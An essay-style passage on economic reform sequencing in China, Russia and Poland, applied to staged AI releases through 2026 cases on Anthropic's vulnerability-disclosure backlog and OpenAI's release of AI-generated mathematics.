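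In the same survey, 18.5% of working-age men and 26.4% of working-age women said they had lost a job involuntarily at least once. Giles puts unemployment among registered urban residents at 11.1% in 2002. That is lower than Poland's 16% in 1993, but it leaves out everyone who had stopped looking for work.

State firms offered older workers early retirement on fairly generous pensions, which they kept in full if they found another job. Giles concludes that these pensions, more than discrimination, explain why so many older women left the workforce. Younger and middle-aged people who lost their jobs often got nothing, and middle-aged women were much less likely than men to receive benefits. Retraining helped laid-off workers find jobs in Wuhan but made little difference in Shenyang.

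Where people lived mattered a great deal, as it had in Russia's company towns. In 2002 about 5% of China's urban population was poor, but the rate was nearly 17% in five north-eastern cities that had exhausted their main mineral or other resource.

Gradualism therefore postponed this dislocation rather than preventing it. Giles argues that the delay probably made the layoffs less severe, because more of the older workers were close enough to retirement to leave with a pension, and people starting work after 1992 knew not to count on a state job for life. A man aged 42 when the reforms began in 1978 reached the normal retirement age of 60 in 1996, just before the worst of the layoffs. The government also had time to change how people got pensions, housing and health insurance. There were also far more jobs outside the state sector than in 1978, although Giles found that private firms hired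 only a fraction of the laid-off workers.

But delaying the layoffs meant that the state spent years lending to firms that could not repay, which left the banks in serious trouble. The delay also did little for 45-year-old workers who lost their jobs in 1998 after spending their whole careers in one factory.

Chi, Freeman and Li, in *Adjusting to Really Big Changes*, take a more favourable view of the period from 1989 to 2009. They found that people who entered the labour market in bad years soon caught up with those who entered in good years, and did so faster than in rich countries. They attribute this partly to rapid growth and frequent job changes, and they thought the market had adjusted about as well as anyone could expect. The finding is encouraging for young people, who could move into the new economy from the start, but it is limited evidence about the older workers whom Giles and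 his colleagues studied.

### Slow reform or surplus farm labour

Some economists think the pace of reform had little to do with China's success. In *Structural Factors in the Economic Reforms of China* (1994), Sachs, Woo and colleagues instead credited the country's huge farm workforce. Woo's later article gives each country's employment shares at the start of reform.

| | China, 1978 | Russia, 1985 |
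|---|---|---|
| State firms | 18.6% | 93.1% |
| Collective farms | 72.0% | 6.0% |
| Everyone else | 9.4% | 0.9% |

If new firms had needed a tenth of the workforce, those in China could have hired about one farm worker in seven, while those in Russia would have had to take nearly all their workers from state firms. Russian state workers had little reason to leave, because subsidies made their jobs worth keeping even when they would have been far more productive at a new firm. Chinese farmers had no such subsidies, so once the government relaxed its restrictions on movement, they left for better-paid work and almost everyone gained. Russia could not expand its new firms without shrinking its state firms, and the people in the state firms had the power to resist.

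On this argument, copying China would not have helped Russia. A perfectly enforced quota would have kept coal flowing to the steel mill, but it would also have kept the mill's workers where they were. Sachs (1996) wrote in *Reforms in Eastern Europe and the Former Soviet Union* that East Asian gradualism "could not, and did not, work" in that region. Woo judged that partial reform under communist rule had failed in Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union. He saw China's gradualism as a compromise between party leaders who wanted a market economy and others who wanted to keep central planning, rather than a policy chosen for its economic merits.

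Qian replies that surplus labour explains too little of China's growth. Most of that growth came from industry and services, and farming's share of the workforce fell from over 70% in the late 1970s to under 50% by 2000. Farmers could change jobs only because there were new firms to hire them, and creating those firms required reform outside farming. Many other poor countries have surplus farm labour but have not grown at 9% a year.

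Other defenders of the Chinese approach, among them Barry Naughton and Thomas Rawski, argued that gradual reform had made even the state firms more efficient. They attributed the firms' falling profits to increased competition rather than declining efficiency. Woo rejected this, and Qian largely agreed with him about the large state firms, calling their reform a "miserable failure". The layoffs fit Woo's view better, though a firm can become more efficient and still have far too many workers.

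China's farm workforce probably explains much of why the country could grow without first taking workers from the state sector. The protected quotas, not the farm workforce, explain why the first fifteen years of price reform did so little harm to the mills and their workers. Vietnam's experience suggests that a mostly rural country could have freed its prices faster than China did and still grown, but nobody has shown that faster reform would have protected China's state workers as well.

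### Protected quotas for an AI release

An AI version of the two-track system would have to work in reverse, because AI makes some kinds of work cheaper, whereas price reform made coal more expensive. Suppose a company pays its translators 3 a page for 100 pages a month, and a newly released AI can do the work for 1 a page. A protected quota would require the company to keep buying 100 pages a month from the translators at 3, but let it use AI for any extra pages. The translators would keep their 300 a month, and the company would pay no more than before for those pages and 1 for each extra page. It would give up the 200 a month it could have saved by using AI for the first 100 pages too.

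Under such a scheme, the public could have the AI on the first day, so the scheme is an alternative to withholding. Staged release alone guarantees the translators nothing, because a single approved customer could replace all of its translators at once.

A developer could not run the scheme alone. Someone would have to know what each person had earned from the work before the release, and then make the buyers keep paying. Chinese officials had the plan to consult, and a modern government would have payrolls and tax records, but these could easily miss freelancers and informal workers. Only a government could enforce the payments, and buyers would have as strong a reason to dodge them as the mine had to divert its coal.

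A guarantee tied to the employer would also fail as it did in China. A new company with no translators to protect could charge less than one still paying them an extra 200 a month, and would eventually drive it out of business. The guarantee would therefore have to belong to the worker and continue if the employer closed, funded by taxpayers or by a charge on AI use that every company paid. China's early pensions came close to this, since people kept them whatever they earned next. They also had a drawback. Giles found that people with these pensions were the least likely to return to work, though they were also older than most.

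Deciding who should qualify is harder. China protected people who already had permanent posts and put most new recruits on contracts. A rule based on past earnings would likewise cover a fifty-year-old translator but exclude a student in the last year of a translation degree, who may never find work in the field. The government would also have to set an end date. China's state workers had about eighteen years between the start of reform and the mass layoffs, in one of the fastest-growing economies in history, and many of them still needed longer.

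## How law and administration adapted to fast and slow reform

China could protect its steel mills only because it had officials who could enforce a quota. A market economy also needs courts that can settle disputes over shares and regulators that can stop managers from stealing from their own companies. A government can build these institutions before or during reform, or it can reform first and hope that the new owners will demand them. Russia mostly reformed first when it gave away its large firms. Poland had a securities regulator before it sold many of its large firms, and China tried out new rules in a few places at a time.

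### Voucher privatisation in Russia

In the summer of 1992 President Yeltsin ordered large state firms to become joint-stock companies, with the state holding all the shares at first. Each firm's workers and managers then voted on how many shares to take for themselves. Most chose to buy 51% of the voting shares, which were very cheap because their price was based on old accounts that ignored inflation.

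From October, every citizen could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could sell it, exchange it for shares in an investment fund, or bid with it when a firm auctioned some of its remaining shares. In the simplest auctions, bidders split the shares on offer in proportion to the vouchers they bid. If they bid 2,000 vouchers for 10,000 shares, each voucher bought five shares.

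Hoff and Stiglitz (2004) report in *After the Big Bang* that by July 1994 Russia had turned 14,000 medium and large firms, about 70% of its industry, into joint-stock companies. Managers usually ended up in control, because the other owners were workers and voucher holders who each had very few shares. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 investment funds that held shares in about 5,000 firms. They concluded that insiders dominated the firms and that the funds had relatively little effect on how managers ran them.

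The reformers hurried partly because they feared that a later government would reverse the reform, but they were also betting on how privatisation would change politics. Shleifer and Vishny, who had advised on the programme, wrote in 1998 that privatisation creates owners who then lobby for laws to protect property. Institutions, on this view, "would follow private property rather than the other way around". The bet was reasonable, because a factory owner has more to gain from enforceable contracts than a ministry official does, and under planning hardly anyone had a reason to ask for commercial courts. Waiting would also have given managers more time to take the assets of state firms, which they were already doing.

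### Why owners might prefer weak courts

Observers of Russia used to ask why anyone would steal Gazprom, the world's largest gas producer, when they could make billions from it. One possible reason is that Gazprom's managers officially owned 35% of the company. If they left $100 in Gazprom instead of diverting it to a business of their own, it had to grow to about $286 before their share of it was worth $100. They also had to trust that nobody would take that share away in the meantime.

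Hoff and Stiglitz built a model of this choice. Each owner of a privatised firm either invests in it or strips it, which means selling off its assets and moving the money somewhere safe. Owners who invest vote for the rule of law, and owners who strip vote against it. In one example, if x is the share of owners who strip, the chance that the rule of law arrives is

p = (1 − x)²

An owner who invests gets 1 if it arrives and ¼ if it does not, so investing is worth p + ¼(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that it arrives. Owners differ in how good they are at stripping assets, and their payoffs from stripping are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

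If no owner strips assets, the rule of law is certain, investing is worth 1, and nobody wants to strip. If a tenth of owners strip anyway, the chance of the rule of law falls to 81% and investing is worth only 0.86. The 14% of owners who could get more by stripping then do so, which lowers the chance again, and in the next round 20% strip. The process stops when two thirds of owners are stripping and the chance of the rule of law is one in nine. The average owner then gets about 0.56, although each would have got 1 if all had invested. No owner can fix this alone, because one vote hardly changes the outcome.

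The result depends on how badly investors do without good courts. In this example, they get a quarter of what they would get under the rule of law. If they got more than half, the spiral would die out. Mediocre courts could therefore be enough, provided they exist before the firms change hands.

A minority of owners who support the law even against their own interests would also have a disproportionate effect. If a fifth of the owners in the example were like this, the share who strip assets would settle at a third, and the chance of the rule of law would rise from 11% to 44%. Hoff and Stiglitz thought Russia had too few such people, partly because criminals and corrupt managers had gained control of firms through official privatisations.

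One assumption in the model favors the reformers, which is that no owner is powerful enough to buy private protection from the state. Russia also had several features that made asset stripping more attractive than usual. Oil and metals are easy to sell abroad. Inflation had destroyed savings that people might have invested, and very high interest rates then made borrowing expensive. Owners could send their money to countries with good courts, which gave them less reason to want good courts at home. Between 1995 and 2001, more than $15–20 billion left Russia each year, or about 5% of GDP.

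A 1999 survey by the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development asked firms whether they trusted the legal system to uphold their contracts and property rights. The table shows some of the answers, which Hoff and Stiglitz present alongside figures for output and exports.

| Country | Firms that did not trust the legal system | Output in 2000 (1989 = 100) | Fuel and minerals as a share of exports |
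|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 23% | 83 | 9% |
| Poland | 25% | 127 | 17% |
| Hungary | 29% | 104 | 7% |
| Czech Republic | 55% | 98 | 8% |
| Lithuania | 65% | 65 | 18% |
| Russia | 73% | 63 | 53% |

The evidence against vouchers is mixed. The Czech Republic, Lithuania and Russia had all relied heavily on them, but Slovenia had also given its citizens ownership certificates, and only 26% of Slovenian firms distrusted the legal system. Hoff and Stiglitz warn against reading much into the export figures, because the figures cover only fourteen countries and because weak courts can disrupt complex manufacturing and so make a country more dependent on raw materials.

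Shleifer and the political scientist Daniel Treisman defended the Russian reforms in 2003, arguing that weak investor protection and corruption were normal for a middle-income democracy and that the United States had been much the same for part of the nineteenth century. Hoff and Stiglitz reply that, according to legal historians, property and contracts were far more secure in nineteenth-century America than in Russia in the 1990s.

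Some of the strongest criticism of rapid mass privatisation came from people who had supported it. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, had hoped that the profit motive would quickly revive the old state firms. They concluded that rapid mass privatisation leads to massive self-dealing unless a country can already control it. In self-dealing, managers and controlling shareholders use a company's money for their own benefit. Russia adopted laws to protect shareholders in 1995 and 1996, after the voucher programme had ended, and barely enforced them. The paper reports that company managers and the new rich successfully opposed a strong securities commission.

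They also blamed punitive taxes, corrupt officials and organised crime, which could make an honest business unprofitable even for an owner who wanted to build one. They accepted that managers would have stolen from state firms too, though perhaps less. The Russian record is therefore strong evidence against the prediction that owners would soon demand good law, but weaker evidence that state ownership would have protected the firms' assets.

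### Poland's mixed speeds

Poland freed most prices on a single day but took years to privatize its large firms. In March 1991 parliament passed a securities law that created a regulator and required companies to publish an approved prospectus before selling shares to the public. The Warsaw Stock Exchange opened the next month with five companies. Judges could still use Poland's 1934 commercial code, so the country did not have to write all its company law from scratch.

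Where the market began with five companies, the regulator had time to learn its job. Russia created 14,000 joint-stock companies in about two years, and a regulator that could examine a hundred a year would have needed 140 years to examine them all.

Polish state firms began to change before they had new owners, because the government had cut their subsidies and they had to compete with imports and new private businesses. When the mass privatization scheme finally began in 1995, the state put some 500 firms into fifteen investment funds and gave one fund the largest stake in each firm, so that somebody had both the power and a reason to watch the managers.

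The Czech government distributed vouchers in the early 1990s but did not set up a separate securities commission until 1998. Fund managers and company insiders took so much out of Czech firms that the practice became known as "tunnelling". The Czech Republic was richer than Russia and close to Germany, so its problems suggest that these advantages could not fully make up for the lack of a regulator.

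Poland's sequence was partly an accident. Politicians, managers and workers' councils could not agree on who should get the large firms, which delayed the mass privatisation scheme for years. Poland also had powerful organisations outside the state that could hold a government to account, including the Catholic Church and the Solidarity trade union, and Russia could not have gained similar ones by reforming more slowly.

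Still, Poland shows that a government can reform different things at different speeds. Officials can free prices overnight, since they mostly just have to stop controlling them, but selling a large company safely requires judges, accountants and inspectors whom the country must first train. The same distinction could help with AI. A developer could release a better translation tool at once, because dealing with bad translations doesn't require a new agency. An AI that prescribes medicines should wait until a regulator can investigate its mistakes. Releasing it early to force the regulator to act would repeat Russia's bet, and companies profiting from weak rules might oppose stronger ones.

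### How China tried out its policies

China had very little commercial law in 1978, and its leaders began reforming without trying to write it all first. They usually tested a new policy in a few places before extending it. A central ministry publishes guidelines and selects some provinces, which choose cities or counties to take part. Each city or county writes its own plan. If the results look good, the ministry adds more places, presents the best as models and eventually makes the policy national. Party officials call this going "from point to surface". The Communists had used a similar method for land reform in the 1940s, when they had too few capable staff to reform every village at once.

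The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls China's method of reform "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials can try unusual solutions, but the central leadership decides which ones spread. *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (Heilmann 2009) presents this combination as the main explanation for how China adapted. Heilmann argues that reformers could not have planned the best sequence in advance, because they did not know which policies would work and could not agree on what the state sector should eventually look like.

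The reform of state firms shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of local trials. By the mid-1980s, Chinese officials understood that they had to reform firms, government offices and welfare together, since a factory that houses its workers and pays their pensions cannot easily dismiss them. They tried linked reforms in a few places, but the trials soon stalled. They kept trying through the 1990s while the firms' debts grew. Heilmann argues that even the failures taught officials what reform would cost and what to avoid. In his account, they made their largest changes when the Asian financial crisis of 1997 forced them to act, and by then they could draw on years of trials.

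Heilmann (2008) concedes in *Experimentation under Hierarchy* that this experimentation may look economically wasteful, because it left state firms' privileges intact until the mid-1990s. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, Heilmann (2008) writes that trials succeeded where political elites could benefit from supporting private and foreign business, but largely failed to provide social goods, which required public pressure and strict enforcement by the central government.

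### Why the trials looked better than the policies

Heilmann admits that researchers cannot observe policy learning as it happens and have to infer it afterwards. Wang and Yang (2021) measured part of it in *Policy Experimentation in China*. They collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 policy trials started by central ministries. A typical trial had more than two rounds and lasted a little over two years. About 54% of the policies eventually became national. The sample leaves out local ideas that never received central approval, so it probably underestimates how often new ideas failed.

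China's planning commission says that trial sites should be fairly representative of the country. Wang and Yang found that in 80.7% of cases, the trial sites had higher income per person than places that did not take part. This bias toward richer places was stronger when the government had not already set a timetable for national adoption, and so had the most to learn from the trials.

Nearly half the bias came from politics. Local leaders with better promotion prospects took part in more trials, and those who took part in successful ones were more likely to be promoted. When a new minister had previously worked in a province, that province received 28.8% more of the ministry's trials. Places with recent unrest received fewer trials.

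Local governments also put more effort into policies during a trial, with counties raising spending in the relevant area by more than 5% for each additional trial and ambitious leaders raising it further. Wang and Yang found no such increase in other counties when the policies went national. A trial of a new farming policy might therefore measure the combined effect of the policy and extra money that most counties would never get.

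The central government did not fully correct for any of this. Wang and Yang looked at counties that had received unexpected income from land sales unrelated to the policy on trial. If a county's land income doubled during a trial, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Officials had apparently credited the policy with some of the effects of the extra income.

When policies went national, their average effect on local growth was 74% smaller than in the trials. A policy that seemed to add 1 percentage point to growth in a trial would add only about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Places that resembled the trial sites benefited more, so testing policies mainly in rich areas tended to select ones that suited those areas.

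In one long trial in China, later rounds corrected the misleading results of the early ones. From 2003, the government let some counties deal directly with their provincial government over money, bypassing the city government in between. The first counties were much richer than average, and the policy helped them. Later rounds brought in poorer counties, where it slowed growth. Wang and Yang estimate that if the policy had applied nationwide, the gains and losses would have cancelled out. The government ended the trial in 2015 without making the policy national.

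Wang and Yang leave open whether China would have done better without trials, and later work suggests that central control has serious drawbacks of its own. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) studied 3.7 million policy documents and found that from 2013 local governments increasingly copied Beijing's instructions instead of adapting them. Industrial policies imposed from above fitted local industry 18–22% less well. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms because the central government had told them to. Luo and colleagues estimate that the economic costs of this centralisation were more than four times its benefits. Biased trials may therefore still be better than applying one untested policy everywhere.

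### Learning from a staged AI release

A developer choosing its first outside users is tempted, much as a Chinese ministry is, to pick capable organisations with good engineers, because they are easier to work with and more likely to produce a success. The developer can then give them more help than it could ever give to millions of people. The careers of the staff who report on the results may also depend on the launch.

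Suppose an AI tool saves experienced users 10 hours a month, but beginners lose 4 hours because they miss its mistakes and have to redo the work. If 90% of early users are experienced, the average early user saves 8.6 hours. If only 20% of the public is experienced, the average person loses 1.2 hours. A developer could predict this loss by recording the two groups' results separately and weighting them by each group's share of the public, but not if the trial included no beginners, however long it lasted. Each step should therefore add people unlike the existing users, as China's county trial eventually did.

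Releasing in steps also lets researchers compare people who have access with similar people who are still waiting. If 200 hospitals want a system and the developer can support only 100 at first, it could choose the 100 by lottery. An outside researcher could then compare error rates in the two groups and attribute the difference to the system with some confidence. If the developer picks the 100 best hospitals instead, nobody will be able to tell how much of the difference existed beforehand. The comparison is possible only until all 200 hospitals have the system.

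Someone also has to decide beforehand what result would delay the next step, and publish bad results as well as good ones. When a policy trial failed in China, the government seldom cancelled it openly. The policy usually just stopped spreading, which made it harder for officials elsewhere to find out what had gone wrong.

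## Two AI releases of 2026 compared

In 2026, two groups of outsiders received far more output from withheld AI models than they could check in the time available. Open-source software maintainers, many of them volunteers, received thousands of reports of security flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mathematicians received hundreds of proofs from an OpenAI model that they could not use themselves. Only the maintainers were racing against attackers.

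### How Project Glasswing began

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving Mythos Preview to about 50 partners. These included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other large organisations, along with more than 40 smaller or more specialised ones. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) later described the aim as giving defenders "a window of time" before attackers had anything similar.

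The model was very good at finding flaws in code. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes one in the video software FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. By convention, the finder reports it privately to the maintainers and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Between discovery and publication, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, write the report, design a patch and persuade users to install it.

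### From discovery to repair

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table follows the flaws that the model rated as serious.

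| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| People assessed it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a full check, because the maintainers had asked for them.)

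The main problem was a shortage of people. False alarms were a smaller problem, since 90.6% of the assessed findings were real. Six outside security firms did most of the assessing, and another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so that they had time to design patches.

Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low number of patches, both reasonable in May. Most reports were still well inside the 90-day window, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

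Companies fixed flaws in their own software much faster than open-source projects did. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, companies used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal reporting process. China's farm families had a similar advantage over its factories.

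### The backlog after May

Later counts include flaws of every severity, so they cannot be compared with the 75 patches out of 530. Coopersmith (2026) copied the equivalent totals for May into a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures on the dashboard itself.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
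|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 23 weeks, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23 a week. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of unpatched flaws tripled.

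By November the 90-day window no longer explained much of the gap between reports and patches. It had closed in August for everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May, yet the 629 patches would cover only 39% of those reports even if all of them had been for those reports.

The backlog is probably smaller than 4,458, though. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some will be false alarms, and maintainers may decide that some real flaws are not worth fixing. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed many duplicates from its November totals, but the May totals could still contain some.

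Repairs may also have sped up in the autumn. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. If that count is comparable with the dashboard's, maintainers made about two thirds of all the repairs in the last two months. They would still need well over a year to clear the backlog at that pace, and nearly four years at the average pace since May.

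Anthropic still had far more flaws to report. By November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step".

### Time and staff

Suppose maintainers can repair r flaws a week, and attackers will get an equivalent model in T weeks. However many flaws the defenders' AI finds, the number repaired before the attackers catch up is at most

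r × T

At 23 repairs a week, maintainers can repair about 600 flaws in a head start of 26 weeks. Anthropic could double that number by withholding the model for a year, or by doubling the number of people who repair flaws, without extending the delay. Finding another 10,000 flaws would not increase the number maintainers can repair, but it would help them pick the most dangerous ones to repair first.

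Anthropic's early spending went mostly towards finding software flaws. In April it offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more partners and promised to shift support from finding flaws to fixing them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

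Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later, though the US government soon ordered the company to suspend it. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, mainly by patching flaws and automating repairs. The fund provides credits for Claude, which can write patches, but projects still need maintainers who know whether a patch will break something else.

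The best public figures are for open-source projects, which are probably the worst-staffed part of the software world. Anthropic has not published how many of the partners' 10,000 serious flaws were repaired. If large companies patched most of them, as Mozilla did, the head start was much more useful than it appears from the dashboard.

### OpenAI announces results without proofs

OpenAI's first releases of AI-generated mathematics were small enough for specialists to read in the usual way. In May 2026 it published one result, which disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more.

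On 28 August OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced the total that day and said the pace had surprised the company's mathematicians. They had been discussing how to inform the field so it could prepare.

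OpenAI's announcement gave no details of the 100 results, and nobody outside the company could inspect them for the next fifteen days, so it did little to help people prepare. A doctoral student two years into an open problem learned that OpenAI might have solved it, but had no way to find out. The student could carry on and risk wasting months, or drop a problem that might still be open.

It could have avoided much of this uncertainty by publishing the list of solved problems at once and the proofs later. But mathematicians would have had to take the list on trust, and some of it might have been wrong.

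OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over companies' decisions.

The group asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release its results, and more than 600 replied. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which the group published on 29 September, first recommends that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If companies have significant results anyway, it recommends that they release them responsibly and "as soon as possible". A clear plurality of respondents supported the recommendations, so the people who would have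 to absorb the results did not, on the whole, ask for a long delay.

Where no human yet understands a proof, AGMAI asks the company to help by searching the literature for earlier versions of the proof's ideas, writing the proof up readably and paying for the work of understanding it. It says existing non-profit institutions should decide how to spend the money, so that AI companies do not end up directing the research.

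### The release of 6 October

A week later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by a model that was still unreleased. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, that nearly every paper came from a single prompt, and that results took about three hours of computing on average.

The model proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, cannot lie in certain regions that nobody had been able to rule out. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told reporters that a human who had done this would instantly get a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, by the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech,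 Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it had drawn on the advisory group's recommendations. It followed some more closely than others.

| What the advisory group recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
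| Have a computer check the proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete computer-checked proofs for 42% |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total of about 4,000 problems |
| Fund the work of understanding the results | Promised to fund workshops, then pledged $5 million nine days later |

The model solved or made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier announcement had implied a success rate of 45%. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, but anyone who had planned around the 45% figure from September would still have made the same kind of mistake as Chinese officials who judged a policy by its first trial counties.

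On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error that broke a construction, and the other two relied on that construction. One withdrawn paper's file name includes the date 18 September. If that is when the model wrote it, the mistake lasted eighteen days inside the company and about one day in public. This slightly favours early release, because outsiders can't check papers they can't see. Another 14 papers needed repairs within the first four days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

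### What computers could check

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Human readers were in short supply, and Lean considerably reduced the amount of checking they had to do. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did.

People still have to confirm that the computer has checked the right theorem. The mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that

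aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone who types this into Lean in the obvious way will get it wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the false statement as a statement, though it will never accept a proof of it. The more serious risk is a correct proof of something slightly different from what the paper claims.

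Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI had never said it did. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries.

An expert can often check quickly whether a theorem's Lean statement matches the original. In some fields, however, the Lean statement alone depends on thousands of lines of definitions that no person has reviewed. The blog's author saw no reason to expect the OpenAI proofs to fail such checks, but five weeks after the release nobody had done them systematically.

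In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) supported a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but were "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They thought a poor job would probably do lasting damage.

### How mathematicians reacted

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection the group blog Proofs and Prompts began two days after the release, includes responses ranging from delight to fury. Roman Sauer was "stunned" to find that the model had applied a favourite trick from Sauer's own papers to two unrelated problems. Xiaolei Wu read through the group theory section and recognised almost every major open problem in the field. Nicholas Williams welcomed the new facts but felt sad that solving problems would no longer set mathematicians apart.

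Henry Wilton called the release "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for". Wilton argued that open problems give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and that OpenAI had used up a great many of them in one day. It would take months to go through just the proofs Wilton cared about.

The Association for Human Mathematics went further, calling the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026). It also accused the company of ignoring the advisory group's central request, to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. The accusation is accurate, but the group had also asked OpenAI to publish any existing results quickly, so holding them back would have gone against the group's advice.

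Wilton's complaint was partly about speed, but releasing the papers in steps would have had limited benefit. The model was less than six weeks old on 6 October. If OpenAI had spread the 722 manuscripts evenly over those weeks, mathematicians would have received about 18 a day. Over a full year they would still have received two a day, each in a specialism where perhaps a few dozen people could judge it. A year-long release might have let each field deal with one shock before the next, but during that year people would have been working on problems that OpenAI had already solved.

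*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), the best-known survey of mathematicians from this period, collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Asked whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, 69.9% said less likely. The survey was open from 17 September to 8 October, but almost everyone answered before the sudden release on 6 October, so it cannot settle whether that release did harm.

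The figure therefore measures the mood beforehand, but after the August results and the Navier–Stokes proof. It is consistent with the argument that people begin to leave an occupation once they expect it to shrink, before anything has replaced them. It also suggests that keeping the model private did not protect young researchers from the news. But Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check, and they distributed it through department mailing lists and word of mouth, which may have attracted the most worried people. Respondents who said they were less likely to stay may also not leave.

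### Who does the checking

OpenAI promised more money only after the release. On 15 October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to pay mathematicians for evaluating AI-generated work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the total includes resources as well as cash. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents OpenAI's share as a response to the criticism.

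The $15 million might be enough. If a specialist needs a month to check and understand one manuscript, the remaining 719 would take one person 60 years, and the money would pay $250,000 a year. Leech and colleagues guess that the computing for a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000, so checking a result may cost at least twenty times as much as producing it. Money also cannot quickly create more people who understand an obscure branch of algebra, and those who do already have jobs, students and other papers to referee.

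Software maintainers were also short of time, but delay was more harmful in their work. An unpatched flaw becomes more dangerous as other companies catch up with Mythos Preview, whereas a proof can go unread for a year without hurting anyone except people whose careers depend on knowing whether it is right. A head start was therefore more useful in cybersecurity, and Anthropic was right to give one. It would have been more useful still if Anthropic had hired the reviewers and paid the maintainers before it began scanning a thousand projects. OpenAI had less reason to withhold its results, but it could have used the weeks before October to recruit readers in each field.

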